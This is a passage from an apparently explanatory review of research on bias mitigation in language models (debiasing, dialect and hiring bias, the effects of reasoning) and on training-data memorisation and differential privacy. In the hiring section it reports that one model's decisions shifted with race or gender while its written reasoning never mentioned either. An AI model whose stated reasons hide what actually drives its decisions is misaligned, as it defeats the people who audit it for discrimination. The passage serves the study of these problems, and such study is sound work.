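The early work concerned word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words with similar uses lie close together. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, searched for pairs of words related in the same way as "she" and "he". One result was "midwife" and "doctor", which 10 raters called biased. Their main remedy finds a direction $g$ of length 1 that separates female from male words, and removes that component from the vector $w$ of every word that ought to be neutral:

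$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\, g$$

After this, the pair that drew the most objections was "hostess" and "bartender", with 8.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that such methods mostly hide the bias. A word such as "nurse" may no longer lie closer to "she" than to "he" but can still lie close to other stereotypically female jobs. They found that the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender bias, and that they could recover the bias from those distances. The methods reduced bias as they defined it, but their definition was too narrow.

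Later methods had clearer guarantees. INLP, introduced in *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020), trains a linear classifier to predict the group from a model's representations, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats, because other directions can still reveal the group. According to *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), one well-chosen projection protects about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changes the rest of the representation less.

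LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) calculates the smallest linear change that makes the groups' average vectors equal. No linear classifier can then predict the group better than one that always gives the same answer. A developer needs group labels to fit LEACE but not to use it, so it suits a model with many users better than most fairness methods do.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and, strictly, only the data used to fit the eraser. If one group occupies two opposite corners of a square and another group occupies the other two, both groups have their average in the centre. LEACE then has nothing to remove, yet a curved boundary separates the groups perfectly. Nonlinear classifiers can also recover erased attributes in practice. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase attributes from the representations of face photographs in four image models.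 A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, the score for guessing, and at most 0.554 on new data. A small neural network scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

He and colleagues were mainly interested in privacy, and their study is a good example of a fairness method finding another safety use. Hospitals can share vectors from an image model instead of the X-rays themselves, but the vectors may reveal more than the recipient needs. The researchers took finding a collapsed lung as the permitted task and tried to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. Tubes are far more common among patients with collapsed lungs, and this association caused trouble:

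| Score (0.5 = guessing) | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Finding a collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

A score that tracks collapsed lungs will be higher on average for patients with tubes. LEACE forces the two groups' averages to be equal, so a linear score that still tracks the disease has to offset the difference in disease rates. In this case, treated collapsed lungs became harder to detect than untreated ones. He and colleagues show that this is another form of the conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds. Their alternative removes only the differences among patients with the same diagnosis. It recovered most of the lost accuracy without making tubes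 easier to detect, but on the face photographs, where most associations were weak, its advantage was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Erasing within each outcome also holds up better when populations change. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) proves that representations matched across groups within each outcome stay matched if an outcome becomes more common in one group, while representations matched only overall may not. But the developer has to specify the task, which removes much of the appeal of cleaning a representation once for every use. The method in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) is stronger and prevents even nonlinear classifiers from recovering the erased concept in a toy example, but the developer has to know in advance which concept to erase.

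### Debiasing a model before others adapt it

Most developers now start from a model that someone else has pretrained. Debiasing that model once would save them a great deal of effort if it protected everything built on it. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested whether such protection carries over in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, using RoBERTa-base, a small language model. Hate-speech classifiers built on such models tend to label harmless sentences as hateful when they mention groups such as Muslims. The researchers reduced this bias while training the model on one collection of posts, then trained it further on another without mitigation.

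The scores below add up how far the false-alarm rate for each group's name departs from the overall rate, so lower is better:

| Final training data | No earlier training on posts | Earlier training, no mitigation | Earlier training with mitigation | Mitigation in final training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, after other Gab posts | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Gab, after Stormfront posts | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
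| Stormfront, after Gab posts | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Earlier training reduced the bias even without mitigation, so the third column of figures should be compared with the second. By this comparison, mitigation removed 43% of the remaining bias when the posts came from the same collection, but only 13% and 17% when they came from different ones, and these two smaller reductions are within the variation between runs. Mitigating bias in the final training worked much better in all three cases.

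A test on posts in African American English was more encouraging. Mitigating bias on one collection before training on another reduced false alarms from 21.0% to 18.8%, although applying mitigation directly in the final training had made them slightly more common. Jin and colleagues also tried to mitigate several biases at once, but the results were unstable. These findings suggest that some of the benefit can survive further training, but a developer can't count on it without testing the final model.

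Steed and colleagues were more sceptical in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), which introduced the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that biases from pretraining reappear as harmful behaviour after adaptation. According to *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), it was one of several studies that found little such transfer when developers trained BERT-like models further for a task. If the final model's bias depends little on the pretrained model's bias, debiasing the pretrained model won't reduce it much.

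Sivakumar and colleagues found the opposite for later models that users adapt with instructions alone. They tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two occupations. For each occupation, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she", both in plain text prediction and in response to a prompt. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of biases correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. This makes sense, since a prompt leaves the parameters unchanged. A simple prompt still reduced the average bias in Llama 3 70B from 22% to 10%, but the same occupations remained the most stereotyped.

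Debiasing by prompt didn't transfer reliably between models. The most effective published technique that Sivakumar and colleagues tried replaced loaded terms with neutral placeholders before asking the real question. It cut the average bias of Llama 3 8B from about 27% to 6% and the correlation to 0.69, but the correlation stayed above 0.9 in Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B. The researchers suspect that models need to reason well to benefit from such prompts. Four models are too few to establish that, and Llama 3 70B, the best reasoner of the four, still had a correlation of 0.88.

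Changing a model's weights may work better. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes weight changes that reduce bias in base versions of Llama and Mistral. The same changes also strongly reduced bias in the instruction-tuned versions, with only a small loss in language ability. The paper concludes that once developers have an unbiased base model, they will no longer need to debias each model separately. The evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because an instruction-tuned model shares nearly all of its learning with its base. A new generation of models has different weights, so its developers would have to derive the changes again.

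## Fairness: bias in general-purpose models

Users can write a single sentence asking a general-purpose model for an unbiased answer, without the labelled data that older fairness methods usually need. Such requests worked poorly on small models and much better on large ones, so greater capability seems to have made this mitigation effective. It works best when the question makes the risk of bias obvious. But tests using dialect and realistic hiring prompts have exposed biases that remained after developers trained models against bias or users told them to avoid it.

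### Asking for an unbiased answer

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Anthropic had trained all of them with human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. Each model answered the same questions in three ways: with no instruction, as a control; with a request to avoid bias; and with that request plus a step in which the model first wrote out how to avoid bias.

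The first test used BBQ's ambiguous questions, whose text doesn't give enough information to answer them. One asks whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable booking a taxi on a phone. The bias score runs from 0 for no bias to 1 if every answer follows a negative stereotype. Without an instruction to avoid bias, the score stayed near 0 in models below 22 billion parameters, then rose to about 0.20 as models got larger. In the largest model, the instruction alone cut the score by about 43%, and combining it with written reasoning cut the score by about 84%.

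The mitigation had a stronger effect in larger models, but larger models were also more biased without it. If the largest model started at a bias score of about 0.20, the request alone lowered it to about 0.11, which is still worse than the small models' scores with no mitigation. The small models' low scores don't show that they are fair, because a model that picks between the two people at random also scores 0.

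In the second test, models filled in pronouns for people in various occupations. Without an instruction, their use of female pronouns correlated at about 0.6 with women's real share of each job. Asking them to avoid stereotypes lowered the correlation only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. When the largest model also wrote out its reasoning, the correlation fell close to 0, mostly because the model chose neutral pronouns. When the researchers gave it the employment figures and asked it to match them, the correlation came close to 1. A user can therefore choose, in plain language, between conflicting ideas of fairness.

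In the third test, models had to say whether a law professor should admit a student, and only the student's race varied. With no instruction, the largest model favoured white students by 3 percentage points. With the request and written reasoning, it favoured Black students by 7. The amount of human-feedback training had an even larger effect. With the request alone, the same model favoured white students by 15 points after 50 training steps, treated the groups equally at about 600, and favoured Black students by 10 points after 1,000. A developer who wanted equal treatment would have had to measure the gap during training and stop when it closed. That requires a test designed for the particular decision, which a plain instruction had seemed to make unnecessary.

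The threshold of 22 billion parameters for moral self-correction probably depends on how developers train a model. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) argues that size is less of a barrier. Researchers also disagree about what models are doing when they correct themselves. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes from models' behaviour and internal activity that they are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback.

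### Dialect and word associations

Covert bias appears in a model's decisions or associations even though its direct answers reject it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested twelve models for it, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (later published in *Nature* as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*). They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, such as "they be feelin too real" with "they feel too real", and also used a second set of unpaired tweets. The prompts asked what kind of person would say each text and never mentioned race.

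When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 used words such as "intelligent" and "brilliant", but it associated African American English with "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text, the models preferred conviction 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

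Larger models understood the dialect better and showed less overt prejudice, but more covert prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor with human-feedback training. They rated the adjectives that each model associated most strongly with African Americans or the dialect, from −2 for very negative to 2 for very positive:

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
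| Names African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shows the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The small change in the second row is not statistically significant. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and their training may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern makes sense if developers filter out and train against the racism they recognise, as Hofmann and colleagues suggest, but few think to look for prejudice against a dialect.

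Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found a similar split with a test from psychology. They gave eight models a shuffled list of words and asked them to write one of two group names after each. For school subjects and the names "girl" and "boy", the score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(\text{girl},\text{humanities})}{N(\text{girl})} + \frac{N(\text{boy},\text{science})}{N(\text{boy})} - 1$$

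where $N(\text{girl})$ counts all the words that the model paired with "girl", and $N(\text{girl},\text{humanities})$ counts the humanities subjects among them. In one reply, GPT-4 paired each name with seven subjects, five of which fitted the stereotype. The score is then $5/7 + 5/7 - 1 \approx 0.43$, where 0 would be unbiased and 1 fully stereotyped. With "black" and "white" and a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, GPT-4 gave every pleasant word to "white" and every unpleasant one to "black", for a score of 1.

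The models showed significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, and larger models tended to show more. This doesn't mean that larger models discriminate more, because the test forces a choice, and the words "black" and "white" have old associations with bad and good that aren't about people. When Bai and colleagues asked for decisions instead, such as which of two candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one, the bias was weaker and had no clear relation to model size. GPT-4, for example, still tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive job.

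GPT-4 answered 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions correctly in the same study. The test is therefore close to saturated, and a near-perfect score on it provides very little evidence about whether a newer model has covert bias.

Comparing people directly can make the bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three later models rate the same paired tweets on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap in ratings between the dialects grew when a model saw both versions together, as it would when ranking candidates. It also grew when the prompt named the dialect, which seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues' finding that overt bias is milder. However, Hofmann and colleagues' overt test named African Americans rather than a dialect. Safety training may have taught models to describe the group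 favourably without changing how they rate its dialect.

Kondapally and colleagues also trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap for some traits when the models rated tweets separately, but the improvement didn't hold consistently in side-by-side comparisons.

### Realistic hiring prompts

Even for bias based on names, an instruction that works in a simple test can fail when the prompt resembles a real task. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. In the simple version of the test, the warnings kept racial gaps close to zero.

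The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When these details were Meta's and the models answered only yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, rose from 2 points to 11. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text left the gaps about the same size, so those phrases don't explain them.

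Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with race or gender for 63 résumés, but neither appeared as a factor in its written reasoning, so a manager checking these explanations for signs of discrimination would not have found any.

Karvonen and Marks got better results by editing the models' internal activity. They used a separate set of synthetic examples to find a direction $u$ that distinguishes, for instance, Black from white candidates, and the midpoint $b$ between the two groups' average positions along it. While the model runs, software moves each activity vector $v$ to that midpoint:

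$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\, u$$

This resembles the older method for debiasing word embeddings, except that the older method moves every vector to zero along $u$ rather than to the midpoint. Moving vectors to zero worked for some models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The midpoint edit cut the gaps in four open models to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni group, although the researchers had derived the directions from examples with clearer signs. The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

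The method therefore transferred across prompts and models, though each model needed its own directions. It requires access to a model's internals, so employers can't use it on a closed model. The model's developer could, but Karvonen and Marks didn't test the method on any of the three commercial models.

Some hiring tests find gaps between groups, but in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), an early-stage study, a model acting as a recruiter gave very little weight to gender and ethnicity. Even so, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that the internal signals that influence a model's hiring decisions can differ between groups even where its behaviour doesn't directly show it. A change in the prompt could then expose a difference that an earlier test missed.

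### What safety training did to hiring decisions

The tendency to favour Black and female candidates is widespread. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations, with race, gender and disability stated openly. They compared the models that had received training in instructions and values with earlier experiments on human employers. The figures show how much more or less often the first group succeeded than equally qualified people in the second:

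| Groups compared | Human employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | +4% | +13% |
| Black and white candidates | −32% | +9% |
| Disabled and non-disabled candidates | −41% | −6% |

In a comparison of ten base models with further-trained versions of the same models, the further training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

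These percentages sound worse than they are because the base models hardly responded to anything in the profiles. The same training increased the weight on qualifications by 235% to 352%, so race and gender gained only a little influence relative to qualifications, and disability lost some. Much of the amplification seems to come from the models responding more to the profiles overall. A disabled candidate is still worse off with the trained model than with the base model because the absolute penalty is larger.

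Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in Olmo-3, a family of models whose training data is public. The safety examples in that data mention disability about as often as race or gender, but examples that argue for equal standing are 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This is a correlation in one model family, and the researchers didn't test the effect of adding the missing examples. It does fit Ganguli and colleagues' suspicion that their models showed less bias on race, gender and sexual orientation because people had tried harder to provoke those biases during training. If both explanations are right, safety training against bias mainly protects the groups that its designers thought about.

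### Reasoning before the decision

Reasoning before an answer might give a model a chance to notice a stereotype. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word-pairing test on fifteen stereotypes, with and without reasoning:

| Models | Bias score without reasoning | Bias score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
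| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the clearest because it compares the same model with reasoning on and off. The OpenAI row compares two different models, and Llama reasoned only because the prompt asked it to. Reasoning didn't reduce similar associations unrelated to social groups, such as the link between the word "cause" and bad events, so reasoning may help only where safety training has already marked a topic as sensitive. That could also explain why models from different developers differ so much.

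Results on decisions about individuals were much less encouraging. Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, gave three open models with 32 billion parameters descriptions of people from three standard datasets. The models predicted income, reoffending or credit default, once with the person's recorded sex or race and once with it changed. The change altered the prediction in about 1.7% of 41,404 pairs without reasoning and in 8.6% with reasoning. Reasoning removed 620 of the differences found without it and created 3,508 new ones.

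That is strong evidence that reasoning made these models less consistent, but not that it made them more prejudiced. The gap between groups' overall rates grew in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, shrank in four and stayed about the same in one. If reasoning mainly strengthened a stereotype, the gap should have grown in more of them. Some of the new differences may arise because any small change in wording can redirect a long chain of reasoning. A loan decision that depends on the applicant's sex is unfair to the applicant whatever the cause, but a test that changed an irrelevant detail, such as a reference number, would help to separate sensitivity to wording from prejudice.

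### How far an instruction reaches

Ganguli and colleagues attribute their results to large models learning to follow instructions and to recognise concepts such as stereotyping. If they are right, bias should become easier to remove with instructions as models understand discrimination better. The evidence mostly supports this for explicit questions. The BBQ instructions worked better on larger models, and simple warnings nearly eliminated racial gaps in short hiring prompts. But even for such questions, the admissions test shows that an instruction can make a model overcorrect and favour the other group.

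When cues are indirect, a model may not use the relevant knowledge it has. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT produced stereotyped word pairs and pointed out the bias in them only when a follow-up prompt asked whether it could be wrong. Kondapally and colleagues found that a debiasing prompt reduced the dialect gap in most cases, but the result depended on the prompt's wording and varied between runs. Instructions can sometimes reduce covert bias, but an employer can't yet rely on them to remove it.

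The tests with realistic prompts are clearer evidence that the warnings failed, because Karvonen and Marks included the warnings every time. Those prompts were also longer, and the experiments don't fully separate the effects of length and content. Newer models may follow such warnings better, but a test with a short prompt is still poor evidence that the warnings will work in a hiring system that adds pages of company material.

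Small biases could compound when an agent makes a series of decisions. For example, an agent might search for candidates, shortlist them, mark a written exercise and rank the finalists. If one group passes each of the four steps 50% of the time and an equally qualified group passes 45% of the time, about 6.3% of the first group and 4.1% of the second pass all four. A gap of 5 percentage points per step therefore makes the second group about a third less likely to succeed. Instructing the agent to avoid bias at the final ranking can't help candidates its search never found.

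The biases could also partly offset each other. A Black candidate's name might help them in shortlisting, while their dialect might count against them in the written exercise. The audits and experiments described here test single judgements, so they can't show how often such effects add up or cancel out. To find out, auditors would have to run matched candidates through the whole process and record the result of every step.

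## Privacy: keeping training data from leaking

Larger language models need fewer repetitions to memorize a passage of their training text word for word, so they can leak more of the same data. Changing the training loss has reduced this copying in models with up to 405 billion parameters, though it protects long passages better than short secrets. Differential privacy gives a proven limit on leakage that holds against any later attack, but models trained that way perform like ordinary models from years earlier. Unlearning is the least dependable of the main mitigations, because light retraining often brings the removed content back.

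### Memorisation and model size

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022), a follow-up to the GPT-2 work, found that a model reproduces more of its training text when it is larger, when a passage appears more often in the data, and when the prompt contains more of the passage.

Newer experiments control how often a text is repeated in the training data. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens. They mixed in excerpts from public-domain books, repeated between 1 and 128 times, and then gave each model the start of an excerpt to continue. The smallest model needed about 64 repetitions before it copied substantial stretches word for word, the middle one about 32 and the largest about 16. After 128 repetitions and given a 50-token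 prompt, the largest model continued 248 of 500 excerpts perfectly for 8,000 tokens, compared with three for the middle model.

Xu and colleagues extrapolate that a model with 70 billion parameters might need only two or three repetitions, though a power law through their three points gives about four. Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing AI*, tested models of that size and larger. They trained existing Llama models further on groups of 200 Wikipedia articles, and counted an article as memorised if the model reproduced its last 50 tokens exactly. After six passes, models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorised less than 1% of the articles, while two 70-billion-parameter models had memorised 47% and 67%. Those two models had memorised about 5% after one pass.

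Singh and colleagues' 405-billion-parameter model could already reproduce more than 10% of the control articles, which they had left out of the experiment's training data. It had presumably learned them in its original training, where popular articles may have appeared many times. During the experiment it memorised more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models, and they suspect this is because they used the same training settings for every size.

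A larger model can store more, but it is less obvious why it should need fewer repetitions. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, studied this with random strings of 100 zeros and ones, which contain no patterns to learn. Larger models still memorised them faster. Halfway through training, the researchers replaced all the strings with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had first risen, and the largest one-layer model memorised some new strings after one exposure. Memorising seems to be a skill that models acquire with practice, and larger models kept getting better at it for longer.

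*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers a second explanation. In a small model, training on common material keeps overwriting what the model learned from rare material. A large model has room to learn the common material so well that further training on it causes only weak updates, so what the model learned from rare material survives until that material next appears. Huang and colleagues studied rare tasks, not personal records, but a person's address on one obscure page is also rare material.

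No model can store everything, though. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Nguyen and colleagues got 0.5 to 1 bit on their random strings, also in proportion to size. At 3.6 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much. They conclude that most modern models were trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average record was included, but this conclusion does not cover unusual records.

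### Why one study found no clear effect of size

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. They used invented job applications, student essays containing personal details, and medical cases linked to patient identifiers. When they stopped training each model at its best performance on unseen examples, model size had no consistent effect on memorisation. On the essays, the largest model memorised the most when every model had the same learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the parameters), but the least when they lowered its rate. When they continued training past the point of best performance, larger models memorised more.

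This conflicts with the other results less than it seems to. Singh and colleagues fixed the number of passes, so they measured how much a model stores from a given exposure. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues stopped training each model at its own best point, which may come after fewer passes for a larger model. The model sizes also barely overlap. The comparison in *TRAP* ends at 1.4 billion parameters, and Singh and colleagues saw almost no exact copying below 70 billion.

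The fixed-exposure results are probably the better guide to leading models. Developers pretrain on so much text that performance on unseen text usually keeps improving, so there is no early point at which it is best to stop. By contrast, a hospital that fine-tunes a small model on its own records can probably reduce leakage more by lowering the learning rate and stopping early than by choosing a smaller model.

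### Removing repeated text

Since repetition drives memorisation, an obvious mitigation is deduplication, which removes repeated passages before training. Xu and colleagues cite two studies from 2022. Lee and colleagues found that deduplication substantially reduced memorisation without hurting performance, and Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that it made extraction attacks less successful.

Treating each extra pass in the Wikipedia experiment as a duplicate gives an estimate of how well deduplication works at larger sizes. Going from six passes to one cuts the share of articles the 70-billion-parameter models memorise from 47% and 67% to about 5%, a reduction of roughly nine-tenths. By that measure, deduplication transfers well. But a 70-billion-parameter model still memorises about 5% of articles after a single pass, whereas Xu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model copied nothing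 longer than 50 tokens from excerpts it had seen fewer than eight times. Singh and colleagues suggest that models above some size could leak even perfectly deduplicated data.

Removing duplicate pages can still leave repeated personal data in the training set. Software can find two copies of the same article, but if a phone number appears on twenty pages that otherwise have nothing in common, the software would keep all twenty.

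### Changing what training rewards

Goldfish loss, which Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves some tokens out of the training cost. Apart from a scaling factor, the cost becomes

$$\text{cost}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -m_t \log p_t(\theta)$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for the tokens left out and 1 for the rest. A given passage has the same gaps each time it appears, so the model never trains on the missing tokens. When it later tries to recite the passage, it has to guess at each gap, and a wrong guess usually throws off what follows.

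Goldfish loss worked at every size either group tried. Singh and colleagues left out about half the tokens, and memorisation in their 70-billion-parameter models fell to about the level of the control articles. Memorisation rose slightly in the 405-billion-parameter model, probably because that model had already learned the missing tokens in its original training. Goldfish loss therefore needs to be used from the start of training.

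Xu and colleagues trained models with Goldfish loss, which excludes some tokens from the loss calculation, in this case only 2%. They measured copying by how much of the true continuation appeared, in order, in the model's output. Unrelated texts score about 0.18 on this measure. After 128 repetitions in training, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most excerpts, while models trained with Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4 and performed about as well on general benchmarks as models trained without it. Larger models still copied more than smaller ones, so the protection may weaken with size.

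Goldfish loss works better for books than for phone numbers. If a number takes up ten tokens and training leaves out 2% of tokens at random, the chance that none of the number is left out is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. Leaving out half the tokens would cut that to 0.1%, but the model would learn from only half of each passage. This may partly explain why Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who studied short sensitive details, found that Goldfish loss hardly reduced memorisation.

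Xu and colleagues also tried moving the sensitive text later in the training sequence, because models rely heavily on the first tokens of a sequence to retrieve what comes next. They put 4,000 tokens of unrelated, varying text in front of each excerpt. Even after 128 repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model's copying score was 0.181, the level for unrelated texts, compared with 0.965 without the added text.

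The model had still learned a great deal about those excerpts. Its perplexity on the true continuation fell from 82 for excerpts it had seen once to 3.6 for those seen 128 times. (A perplexity of 3.6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 3.6 equally likely tokens.) The researchers only tested outputs in which the model always chose the most likely next token. An attacker who samples thousands of outputs, or has candidate phone numbers to compare, might do better.

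The way a model produces text also affects how much it leaks. Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens throughout a text, often several at a time, instead of writing from left to right. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* that these models leaked substantially less personal information than left-to-right models given the same prompts. But the diffusion models were more likely to reproduce training text verbatim when they filled in fewer tokens per step, so part of the protection depends on a setting that the operator can change.

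### Penalising what only one record explains

None of these methods can tell a useful pattern from a secret. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tried to separate the two by splitting the fine-tuning data in half and training a reference model on one half. They then trained the model they wanted to use on the other half, with this cost for each token:

$$-\log p_\theta(x_t) + w \max\!\big(0,\; \log p_\theta(x_t) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t) - \tau\big)$$

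The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is a penalty that applies only when the model gives a token much more probability than the reference model does, where $\tau$ sets how much more and $w$ sets the size of the penalty. Memorising a particular patient's record triggers the penalty because only the first model has been trained on that record, while learning how doctors reach a diagnosis doesn't trigger it because both models can learn that.

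In tests, this brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of performance. It outperformed about a dozen other methods in models of up to 8 billion parameters. But the tests did not include attacks adapted to the defence, and the final model learns from only half of the data.

The most useful finding may be that an average leakage rate can hide a serious risk to a few people. In one experiment, the answer to 20 of 2,000 training examples was a random number that the model could only memorise. The undefended model memorised nearly all 20, although its overall loss on unseen examples looked healthy. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite a similar result from an audit of medical image models by Knolle and colleagues (2026), in which an attack that barely beat chance on average could identify some patients' records almost perfectly. Those patients disproportionately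 came from under-represented groups.

### The guarantee of differential privacy

Differential privacy addresses this by limiting the effect of every record, including the most unusual one. Let $M$ be a training process that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The process is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

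$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is negligible. An outcome that would have a 1% chance without your record then has at most about a 2.7% chance with it. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy, and if $\varepsilon$ were zero, the record would have no effect.

The standard way to achieve this is to change each step of training:

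1. Pick a random batch of $B$ records. For each one, compute its gradient $g_i$, which is the change to the parameters that this record alone calls for.
2. Clip the gradients, so that any gradient longer than a limit $C$ shrinks to length $C$.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to every parameter's total, and divide by $B$.
4. Update the parameters with the result, and add the step to a running total of the privacy spent.

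In symbols, the update uses

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

where the last term is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ for each parameter.

Clipping means that one record can shift the sum by at most $C$, and the noise then hides a shift of that size. To see how well, take the result of one step and compare its probability with the record to its probability without. If the record shifts the sum by the full $C$, the logarithm of that ratio is itself normally distributed:

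$$L \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}, \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 4$, $L$ averages about 0.03 and exceeds 1 only about 5 times in 100,000. One step therefore satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00005$, where $\delta$ covers the rare results that reveal more. Each further step weakens the guarantee, though more slowly than one might expect, because any given record is missing from most batches.

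The guarantee also holds for anything that someone does with the model later. Let $f$ be any procedure that takes the trained model and produces a result, such as a list of guessed phone numbers. The result falls in some set $T$ exactly when the model falls in the set of models that $f$ maps into $T$. The definition covers every set of models, so it covers that one too:

$$\Pr[f(M(D)) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[f(M(D')) \in T] + \delta$$

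This argument holds however sophisticated $f$ is and however much computing power it uses. $f$ could be an attack that nobody has thought of yet, or an AI system far more capable than the model itself. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that the guarantee also holds whatever the attacker already knows. This is one of the few mitigations that meet the standard of Taylor and colleagues, who wanted safety methods that don't depend on a system failing to think of some strategy.

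### A person with ten records

The weak point is the word "record". Suppose that a person appears in ten records and training protects each of them with $\varepsilon = 1$. Removing the person means removing the records one at a time, and each removal can change a probability by a factor of $e$. With $\delta = 0$, the limit for the whole person is

$$\Pr[M(D_{\text{with}}) \in S] \le e^{10} \Pr[M(D_{\text{without}}) \in S] \approx 22{,}000 \Pr[M(D_{\text{without}}) \in S]$$

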